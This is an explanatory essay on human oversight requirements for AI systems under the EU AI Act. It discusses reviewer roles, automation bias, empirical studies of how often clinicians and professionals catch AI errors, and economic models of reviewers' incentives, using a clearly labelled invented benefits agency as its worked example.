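# Functional and prescriptive human oversight requirements for AI systems, and the role of incentives

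## Human oversight duties and two ways of writing them

A human oversight duty is a legal requirement that people monitor an AI system while an organisation uses it, and step in when its output is wrong or dangerous. The best-known example is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Some of these are parts of products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery (Annex I). Others are used in areas that affect people's rights, such as education, credit scoring and public benefits (Annex III). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Under Article 14, oversight of these systems must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights,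 in particular risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied.

The Act does not define "oversight", but researchers have proposed definitions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. "Deliberate" means that someone has appointed and trained these people for the job. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use the word more narrowly, for review after the event and for work on policy and governance. They call operational measures that prevent failures before or during use "control". The Act's sense of "oversight" is broader than theirs, because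 much of what Article 14 requires, such as the power to stop a running system, is control by their definition.

### Provider, deployer and reviewer

The Act divides human oversight duties between the provider and the deployer, and Article 14 uses both terms as the Act defines them. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software firm sells a tool for assessing benefit claims and a public agency uses it, the firm is the provider and the agency is the deployer. The reviewer is the person, usually one of the deployer's employees, who checks the system's outputs and can accept or reject them. An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change an output.

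Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though neither article places a duty on these reviewers themselves. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources.

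Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch in this division. The provider has to enable reviewers to stay aware that they may rely too much on the machine. But the deployer controls many causes of over-reliance, such as workload and the working environment, and Article 26 does not mention the problem. They argue that the deployer's duty to supply "necessary" training and support should cover over-reliance anyway. This is a plausible reading of the two articles together, but the wording does not require it.

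### Approving each decision, or watching and stepping in

People often describe reviewers as being "in the loop" or "on the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines these terms causally, by what happens if the human does nothing. If no decision comes out, the human is in the loop and works as a gate. If the decision goes through anyway, the human is on the loop and works as a switch that can redirect an otherwise automatic process. A case handler at the benefits agency is in the loop if a refusal letter goes out only after they click "approve", and on the loop if it goes out at midnight unless they stop it.

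A reviewer on the loop can also step in at different times. The reviewer may watch decisions as the system makes them and stop one before it takes effect, or may read the logs a week later, which can improve future decisions but is too late to stop those already made. One person can hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a driver whose car asks for confirmation before changing lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects.

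A reviewer in the loop can still rubber-stamp, which means approving outputs without really examining them. Baum and Laux conclude that a person who clicks "approve" on every case without exercising judgement is not an overseer. They also hold that oversight in the proper sense is always an on-the-loop role, because a person whom the process needs in order to run is part of it and may lack the distance to criticise it. Article 14 fits that view badly. Its fifth paragraph, described below, forbids any action until two people have confirmed the system's output, which is a gate by Baum and Laux's own definition. Their concern about distance is still sound, and it applies to the case handler in the agency, who both produces the decisions and is supposed to catch the bad ones.

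A second EU law shows the limits of merely requiring a human in the loop. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many readers take it to require human involvement. In the SCHUFA case, about a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice looked beyond whether a human was involved. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment to mean that a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on the machine's score, even if the responsible person had full power to decide otherwise. They infer that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

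### Functional and prescriptive duties

A functional duty states what oversight must achieve or enable and lets the regulated organisation choose the means. A prescriptive duty specifies how oversight must be carried out, such as how many people must check, who they are, how long they take or what they record. These are the ends of a scale. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, observe that a rule-maker can make requirements as specific as it likes, down to the skills a reviewer must have or the longest time a person may spend on an oversight task.

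A law for the benefits agency could require that oversight minimise wrongful refusals. A more prescriptive law could require that case handlers be able to understand and override each recommendation. A still more prescriptive one could require a trained case handler to confirm every refusal before the letter goes out, and the most prescriptive could add that the case handler must spend at least six minutes on the file and record which documents they opened. Compliance with each version is easier to inspect than with the one before, but the agency has less room to choose a better method.

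Article 14 contains both kinds of wording. Its fourth paragraph is mostly functional. The provider must supply the system in such a way that reviewers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limits and monitor its operation, so as to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
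- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or halt it safely through a stop button or a similar procedure.

These are all abilities, and the paragraph sets no minimum time per case or share of errors that reviewers must catch. Its wording would allow a reviewer to have all five abilities and never use them. The stop button in (e) is closer to a prescriptive requirement, although the phrase "similar procedure" allows other designs. Technical standards are still in preparation and should add some of the detail.

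The fifth paragraph is much more prescriptive. It concerns remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from faces, voices or other bodily features without their active involvement. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of a stadium that compares camera images with a database to find offenders after an incident. Unlocking a phone with one's face does not count. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which include some of the settings where a false match would do the most damage.

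Even this rule is partly functional. It fixes how many people must act and when, but "necessary competence" is functional wording, and the paragraph does not specify what verification involves. Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory preamble, loosens the rule slightly further. The two people may belong to the same organisation, one of them may operate the system, and automatic entries in the system's log can be enough to record that each verified the match.

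Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Under the amended Article 113, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

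Under Article 111, most high-risk systems already on the market before the rules start to apply are subject to them only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

### Automation bias and rational deference

Reviewers approve wrong outputs for at least two reasons, and Article 14 names only one of them, automation bias. This is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, even when other evidence contradicts it. It is an error of judgement by a reviewer who means to decide well but trusts the machine more than it deserves, or stops noticing what it does.

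The concept grew out of research on aircraft cockpits and industrial process control. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that automation leaves people to monitor for rare faults, although experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but she noted that they can write down the figures without taking them in.

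The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the bias in such settings leads people to overlook problems that the system fails to flag and to act on its advice when the advice is wrong. The report also finds evidence of automation bias with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and says the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether users are accountable for the outcome. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, though this figure does not show how often they made errors.

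In rational deference, a reviewer chooses to accept an output unchecked because checking takes more effort than it is worth. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposed that over-reliance results from weighing the effort of engaging with a task against the benefits, and is not an inevitable feature of human thinking. In the formal model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person may accept the machine's answer even when their own would more probably be right, because the gain in accuracy is too small to justify the effort. This is hard to reconcile with much of the research on over-reliance. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), definitions across several disciplines agree that over-reliance is typically unintentional, so those definitions don't cover a reviewer who deliberately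 decides not to check.

The difference matters when drafting a duty because automation bias and rational deference respond to different remedies. Training and warnings about automation bias may reduce it, but they do not change the incentives behind rational deference. A case handler can know what automation bias is and how often the system errs, which satisfies point (b) of Article 14(4), and still approve files unread because reading one takes six minutes and brings no reward. Changing that decision requires making checking quicker or easier, or making its results count for more. Training can help if it teaches people to check faster, but not if it only explains cognitive bias.

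It is hard to tell from outside whether an overseer is inattentive or has decided that the files are not worth opening. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look at the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. A run of ten-second approvals would be such a sign, but a fully attentive person who had chosen not to open the files would leave the same record. A drafter who cannot tell which explanation is correct has little reason to rely on training alone.

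### An invented benefits agency

The benefits agency and all its numbers are invented, and the numbers stay the same throughout. Its AI system makes 10,000 recommendations a month to grant or refuse a benefit, and a case handler has to approve each one before it takes effect. A real system like this would fall under Article 14. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, another page of worked examples, classifies as high-risk a system that recommends to a case handler whether someone should receive unemployment benefit.

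Each month, 200 of the 10,000 recommendations (2%) are wrong. The agency's reviewers can handle a recommendation in two ways. The table shows what happens if they handle every recommendation the same way.

| | Careful check | Glance |
|---|---|---|
| Time per recommendation | 6 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Reviewer time per month | 1,000 hours | about 28 hours |
| Catch rate | 70% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 140 | 10 |
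| Wrong recommendations approved | 60 | 190 |

The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The override rate is the share of all outputs that they override, rightly or wrongly, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs that they override. If the agency's reviewers never overrode a correct recommendation, their override rate would be 1.4% with careful checks and 0.1% with glances. Both figures are low because nearly all the recommendations are correct.

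A case handler who checks carefully finds an error about once in 71 files, or once in roughly seven hours of reading. One who approves everything without reading it is right 98% of the time. For the agency, moving from glances to careful checks takes about 972 more staff hours a month and corrects 130 more errors, or around seven and a half hours for each additional correction.

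## What the reviewer is for, and whether people can do it

Nobody can judge whether a reviewer is doing the job until someone defines it, and laws that require human involvement seldom do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) observe in *Humans in the Loop* that even policymakers who deliberately put a person into an automated process rarely state what they want that person to achieve. The paper lists nine possible roles. One person can fill several at once, and some have nothing to do with making decisions more accurate.

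The benefits agency's case handlers, for example, might be there to catch some of the 200 wrong recommendations each month, or to explain refusals to claimants. A rule has to give them power over the result if they are there to catch errors, and insight into how the system works if they are there to explain refusals.

### Nine roles and what each one needs

| Role | What the person is there to do | What the person needs |
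|---|---|---|
| Correction | Put right outputs that are wrong, unsuited to the case or biased | Evidence other than the output itself, and power to change the result |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A way to notice the failure, working controls, and the skill to do the task by hand |
| Justification | Give reasons for the decision | Insight into how the system reached its output, but no power to change it |
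| Dignity | Make sure a human being deals with the person affected | On one view, only to be there; on another, power to listen and respond |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Power, information and time to decide, if the blame is to be fair |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | Only to be there |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Power to hold a decision back |
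| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | Only to be there |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Knowledge of the system and of the people who use it |

Crootof and colleagues explicitly state what the corrector and the justifier need. Most of the other entries in the last column are inferences from their descriptions of the roles.

Correction is the role most people have in mind, and it covers three tasks. The simplest is catching plain mistakes. Crootof and colleagues give the example of MIDAS, a fraud detection system used by Michigan's unemployment insurance agency. Without human involvement, it flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes many of them did not check, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not reply. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a human had reviewed. The two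 groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure what the reviewers contributed, but the audit does show that many errors can remain after human review.

The second corrective task is fitting a generally sound output to an unusual case. A medical risk score may assume that the patient can have a blood transfusion, and a doctor who knows that the patient refuses transfusions on religious grounds should adjust the score. The third is correcting bias. Crootof and colleagues suggest that this may be why EU lawmakers wanted people to verify facial recognition matches, since such systems have made more mistakes with Black women than with white men. How much a person helps depends on whether they are less biased than the machine.

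A justifier, by contrast, has to understand the recommendation but need not be able to reverse it. If the person telling a claimant why the agency refused a benefit doesn't understand the recommendation, the explanation is made up afterwards. Article 14 of the AI Act requires both abilities, interpreting the output and overriding it, but does not specify which matters more when a deployer can do only one of them well.

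The accountability role is the easiest to abuse. A person who had the power, information and time to make the final decision can fairly be held accountable for it. But an organisation can also blame someone who had none of these, whom Crootof and colleagues, following earlier writers, call a "liability sponge". If the blame also shields the technology and the people who designed or bought it, that person is called a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the driver.

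A reviewer's roles can also conflict, or one can be presented as another. Professionals who want to protect their jobs have a reason to argue that they are needed to catch errors. A legislature that accepts this argument without examining it may overlook the option of reducing errors by requiring a better system. A legislature may also decide that judges should pass sentence even if software could predict reoffending more accurately, because it values the dignity of a human hearing. That choice is defensible, but if the judges then caught few of the software's errors, this would be poor evidence that the rule had failed.

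Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers state the reviewer's role in the rule, or at least require whoever designs or deploys the system to declare it. They inferred both corrective and dignitary aims from the 2021 draft AI Act's goal of reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 14 still states that goal, so deployers still have to make the same inference.

### The MABA-MABA trap

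Drafters who want the reviewer to correct the system's errors usually reason that machines are fast and consistent, people are flexible and understand context, and a process with both will have all of these strengths. Crootof and colleagues call this reasoning the "MABA-MABA trap", from the phrases "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The idea goes back to a 1951 list by the psychologist Paul Fitts, which divided air traffic control work between people and machines according to what each did well.

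The lists contain some truth, but adding a person changes what both the person and the machine do, so the combined system can't be judged by adding up their separate strengths. Automation gives people new tasks, some of which they do badly, such as staying alert while nothing happens. The combination can then have the weaknesses of both. A reviewer can slow the machine down and still, because of the machine's pace, have no time to consider context.

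A 2017 collision involving the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, in which ten sailors died, illustrates the problem. The ship's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain switched it to manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering between stations without realising it. A display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later spent nearly half a billion dollars on a modified version of the same system. Putting a human in control had made the ship less safe because nobody had designed the controls for a human taking over.

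### Green's survey and his two criticisms

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined how widely governments rely on this reasoning. He collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty-three are proposed or enacted laws, eight are policy guidance, and ten concern risk assessment tools used in American criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted the documents by their central principle.

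| Approach | Documents | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Some human involvement, or rights for the person affected where there is none |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | A person who may depart from the algorithm's advice |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A person who can disagree, understands the algorithm and weighs all the relevant information |

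Green's first criticism is that people cannot do what these policies require. A restriction on "solely" automated decisions is easy to escape because, read literally, it allows any decision with token human involvement. The SCHUFA judgment has since narrowed this loophole in the EU. Policies that require human discretion demand more, but Green cites evidence that people often use discretion badly. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often departed from risk assessments, but typically to detain people the tool had recommended for release, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

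The seven documents that ask for "meaningful" input don't define it, and Green doubts that the features usually associated with it help. Judges already had the power to override the algorithm. In several experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output made people more willing to accept it even when it was wrong. Over-reliance also persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output.

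Green's second criticism is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. The Austrian employment service promoted its algorithm for sorting job seekers by calling it objective and precise, then told critics it was only a "second opinion" that a human would review. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that shifting responsibility this way would do harm even if reviewers were reliable, because it draws attention away from the people who chose the system. He would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm, and produce evidence for any oversight they propose, before using the algorithm.

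The second criticism holds up better than the first because it concerns who makes which decision, and better reviewers would not change that. The first is a generalisation about human ability, and it has exceptions. Green himself notes that staff who screened calls about child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. A drafter therefore needs to know under what conditions reviewers succeed.

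### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four such conditions. They see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and hold that a reviewer is effective only if all four conditions are met to a degree that suits the setting.

- **Causal power.** The reviewer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work fails this condition, and so does an override that the organisation ignores by default.
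- **Epistemic access.** The reviewer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. This does not require perfect knowledge or a full understanding of the algorithm.
- **Self-control.** The reviewer can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can work so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** The reviewer wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to the interests of others.

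According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. A drafter can use these conditions to test a rule that assigns the accountability role. If a case handler has no real power to change a refusal, or no access to the file behind it, a rule that makes them answer for the refusal turns them into a liability sponge.

The four conditions best fit reviewers whose role is correction or resilience. A reviewer whose role is justification does not need causal power, as the table of roles shows, and one who is there only to preserve a job does not need to meet any of the conditions.

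Incentives mainly affect the last condition. A case handler at the agency may have an override button, good training and a clear head, and still not want to spend six minutes on a file that is almost certainly correct. But Sterz and colleagues also connect motivation with self-control and epistemic access. A reviewer who doesn't care to open the file, for example, will not know what is in it. They add that duties can conflict. A personnel manager whose job is to invite the strongest candidates may be poor at preventing unfairness if the only remedy is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

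Most of the abilities listed in Article 14(4) fall under the first two conditions. Understanding the system and interpreting its output fall under epistemic access, and the powers to override the output and stop the system fall under causal power. None of the abilities concerns the reviewer's intentions.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

The knee-scan study cited earlier on automation bias compared the accuracy of clinicians alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. Each of the 40 clinicians read the same 200 cases twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without, which produced 8,000 pairs of readings. The clinicians were right 87.2% of the time without the AI and 96.4% with it. The AI alone was right in about 91% of cases, so the combination did better than either one alone.

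The average combines two opposite effects. When the AI was right, its help raised the clinicians' accuracy from about 88% to 99%, but when it was wrong, their accuracy fell from about 77% to 67%. In the terms used for the benefits agency, they had a catch rate of 67% and a false override rate of about 0.7%. The study attributed 132 errors to automation bias because the clinician had been right alone and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. When the researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, all denied that the AI had misled them, so asking reviewers whether they rely too much on a system is evidently a poor way to find out.

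Other medical experiments have found much lower catch rates. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did best, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

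Doctors can also trust AI too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found ten that described over-reliance or related biases. It also found some in which clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing the system make a mistake, even though its performance had stayed within the expected range.

#### When the system itself breaks down

The resilience role includes noticing that a system has stopped working properly, whereas correction means catching an isolated mistake. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of whether people notice such malfunctions. The researchers asked 48 physicians, 18 of them medical students in their final year, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The physicians learned at the start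 that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers then lowered its accuracy in blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and zero. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

With the AI's help, the physicians classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the later blocks they did better than the failing AI, but worse than physicians did without any help. Schlicker and colleagues compare both patterns with *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone.

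The last ten recommendations were all wrong, but only six of the 48 reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable. The figure rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

The experiment also tested a popular remedy by having half of the physicians classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, so that the answer wouldn't influence their judgement. This didn't help, and in the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first. Those who decided first kept up their unaided accuracy throughout, but they lost confidence in it faster than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these physicians wrongly doubted themselves instead of the AI.

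This is one small experiment with an extreme and rapid failure, and every participant went through the blocks in the same order. Green cites experiments in which deciding first improved joint decisions, so this result does not rule out the technique. But a drafter should not write it into law as a proven safeguard. At the benefits agency, it would also require case handlers to assess every claim from scratch, losing most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

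#### When the output is biased

The largest of these experiments concerns bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. The researchers recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and gave each 12 pairs of applicants to choose between. The applicants were real people who had earlier either solved sums or decided how much of a loan to repay.

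The researchers assigned 460 of the professionals to decide alone, 474 to decide with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to decide with a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic.

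The participants followed the two systems equally often, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. German professionals tended to prefer German applicants and Italian professionals Italian ones, and some overrode the fair AI's suggestions to suit these preferences. Reviewers can therefore fail to correct an AI's bias and also introduce their own.

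The pay may have mattered too. Participants earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, and nothing for being fair. In the researchers' checks, the generic models predicted performance more accurately: they were about 91–92% accurate, while the fair ones were 84.5% accurate. Someone who wanted to earn more had little reason to discount the discriminatory advice. The experiment did not vary the pay, so it cannot show how much the pay affected the result.

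The interviews and workshops that followed support the same conclusion. When their company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, participants put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Only 13 volunteers took part in this stage, so the finding is tentative, but it gives reason to doubt that employees will protect applicants against their employer's wishes. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that individual oversight must give way to a wider system of technical measures, workplace culture and clear rules.

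### What sets the successes apart

The knee-scan clinicians caught two-thirds of the AI's errors, while the inexperienced mammogram readers gave the right rating in only a fifth of the cases where the AI was wrong. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of this gap, but some of the differences may help explain it.

The knee-scan clinicians saw a confidence figure beside each diagnosis, based on how often the AI had been right at that level of output. Before they began, the researchers showed them examples of its mistakes and told them not to rely on it fully, especially when its confidence was low. The mammogram readers began with ten correct suggestions in a row, and the heart-sound physicians had a single accuracy figure that soon stopped being true. The knee-scan clinicians, who did best, therefore had some way of telling which outputs to check more closely. They were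 also nearly as accurate on their own as the AI was, and could judge from the scan and the patient's history.

Sterz and colleagues describe another arrangement that directs human effort to cases where the system's answer is uncertain. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the decision goes through automatically. If it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, people choosing from such a set were more accurate than people choosing freely.

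The quality of the AI matters as well, because a good system leaves the reviewer few errors to correct and many correct outputs to spoil. At the benefits agency, careful checks correct 140 wrong recommendations a month. But 9,800 recommendations are correct, and if case handlers wrongly override more than about 1.4% of those, they introduce more errors than they remove. With glances, which correct only ten errors, the limit is about 0.1%. The knee-scan clinicians' false override rate of 0.7% would leave careful checking well worth doing at the agency, with roughly 65 new errors against 140 corrected. It would make glancing worse than no review at all. (This counts all errors equally, which a claimant wrongly refused a benefit might dispute.)

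Schlicker and colleagues offer two possible standards for success: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should do no worse than the person alone. The choice affects whether the review counts as a success. In the first block of their experiment, the physicians failed the first standard, and in the later blocks they met it but failed the second. A drafter who says the reviewer's purpose is correction should also specify which standard applies.

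### Dropping, changing or supporting the role

If the evidence suggests that reviewers will not do what a rule asks, one option is to drop them. Where accuracy is the only aim and the system does better alone, review costs money and adds mistakes. Where the system is not good enough to run alone, Green would improve it or stop using it, since a reviewer is unlikely to make it safe. Michigan's fraud findings support him, because a process that is wrong in 44% of reviewed cases needs more than a reviewer. In the EU, though, a deployer of a high-risk system cannot remove human oversight once Article 14 applies, and a legislature that cares about dignity may want a person involved whatever the error rate.

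The agency could also change the role, so that its case handlers explain refusals and hear objections but no longer claim to check all 10,000 recommendations. That would suit claimants who object, but Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, and that the harm has often happened by the time they get one. The organisation, rather than the reviewer, could watch for breakdowns. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can track results across many patients, are better placed to see a system drift than a doctor with one patient and little time.

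AI can also check people's work. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study on detecting collapsed lungs, reports that AI assistance improved emergency specialists' results on subtle cases by 42.6 points. It also warns that junior doctors, who gain most from correct alerts, may suffer most from wrong ones. The study is evidence that AI can catch human errors, but it doesn't settle who would catch the AI's errors.

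The remaining option is to keep the corrective role and support it. Systems can give reviewers confidence figures, or withhold the outputs most likely to mislead so that reviewers decide those cases unaided. The knee-scan researchers estimated that withholding these outputs would cut automation bias by 41.7%, assuming clinicians would then decide exactly as they had without the AI. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* explores a similar idea, also with simulated decisions instead of real clinicians. Both results justify a trial with real reviewers before anyone writes the method into a rule.

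Most of these aids improve epistemic access, meaning they help a willing reviewer find the errors. A case handler at the agency who saw a low confidence figure would know which file to open, but reading it would still take six minutes and approving it unread ten seconds.

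## What reviewers and organisations gain by approving

Whether a case handler reads a file or approves it unread depends on how much effort reading takes and on what they gain or lose when the decision turns out right or wrong. The agency makes a related choice when it decides how many case handlers to employ and how fast they should work. A drafter who estimates both sets of incentives before writing an oversight duty may find that nobody bound by it gains from careful checking.

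### When a reviewer does better by accepting

In the formal model in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a reviewer can either accept the AI system's answer or work out an answer independently. The better option depends on five quantities.

- P_AI is the probability that the AI's answer is right.
- P_H is the probability that the reviewer's own answer would be right.
- γ (gamma) is what the reviewer gains from a correct final decision.
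- β (beta) is what the reviewer loses from a wrong one.
- λ (lambda) is the effort of working out an answer, in the same units as γ and β.

Accepting is worth P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β on average. Working out an answer is worth P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ, since the reviewer spends the effort whether or not the answer is right. The reviewer accepts if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

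P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The sum γ + β is the reviewer's stake, or how much better off a right decision leaves them than a wrong one. If effort were no burden, the reviewer would accept whenever the AI was at least as accurate as they were. Effort lowers the accuracy they require of the AI, especially when they have little at stake.

Suppose a reviewer working alone would be right 95% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time. The effort of reviewing is 1 and the stake is 10. The reviewer then accepts the AI's answer if the AI's accuracy is at least 0.95 − 1/10 = 0.85, which it is, even though their own answer would be wrong only half as often. To change that decision, an employer would have to raise the stake above 20 or cut the effort below 0.5. Telling the reviewer both accuracy rates would change nothing, because the reviewer in this model already knows them.

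At the benefits agency the gap in accuracy is much smaller. The AI system is right 98% of the time, and careful checks would raise that to 99.4% if case handlers never overrode a correct recommendation. (The condition still holds if P_H is the accuracy of the decision after a careful check.) With a gain of 1.4 percentage points, reading a file is worthwhile for a case handler only if their stake in it is more than about 71 times the effort. Reading takes six minutes, so the stake would have to be worth about seven hours of work. If case handlers also overrode 0.7% of the correct recommendations, as the knee-scan clinicians did, it would have to be worth about 14 hours, and few employees have that large a stake in one routine file.

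Several of the abilities in Article 14(4) of the AI Act, such as interpreting the output correctly, would mainly raise P_H, but this has a limited benefit. Even a case handler who caught every error and introduced none would improve accuracy by only two points, and would need a stake in each file worth five hours of their time.

### Why paying for accuracy gets harder as errors become rare

An employer could try to give reviewers a larger stake in being right by paying them for correct decisions. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argued in 2025 that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, and called the problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, reviewers of a reliable system spend their effort on outputs that are almost always correct, so keeping them vigilant requires ever higher pay.

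*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. In its model, the AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a personal cost of c(e), and corrects an AI error with probability q(e). The employer can see whether the final decision is right, but not the reviewer's effort. The decision is right with probability 1 − p + p × q(e).

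Suppose the employer pays a reward R for each correct final decision. Extra effort changes the result only when the AI is wrong, so its value to the reviewer falls as p, the probability that the AI is wrong, falls. In the simple case Yin and colleagues use for illustration, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, so the reviewer maximises R × (1 − p + p × e) − e²/2 by choosing e = p × R. An effort of 0.7 catches 70% of errors, the same as a careful check at the benefits agency. This effort requires a reward of 35 if the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and 350 if it is wrong 0.2% of the time.

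In the same units, an effort of 0.7 costs the reviewer about 0.25. At a 2% error rate, the employer pays almost 35 per file for that effort, and nearly all of the money rewards decisions that the AI had already got right.

The proof of the general result concerns the last bit of effort a reviewer makes. The expected extra pay for that effort must at least make up for it, and the effort brings extra pay only when the AI is wrong. Pay therefore has to rise with accuracy at a rate of at least some constant divided by p. If pay rises in a straight line, this steep rate applies over the whole range, so the expected payment must be at least proportional to 1/p. A rule could instead keep pay flat at low accuracy and raise it steeply only near perfection. Yin and colleagues show that, for a risk-neutral reviewer, the expected payment must still grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p,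 so it has no upper limit as errors disappear.

This covers random spot checks, bonuses for a high overall score and pay that depends on agreement with other reviewers. When the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the straight-line minimum rises tenfold, but the general minimum rises by only about 60%. The general proof also assumes a single pay rule that works at every error rate, so an employer who rewrites the rule each time the machine improves may do better than the proof implies.

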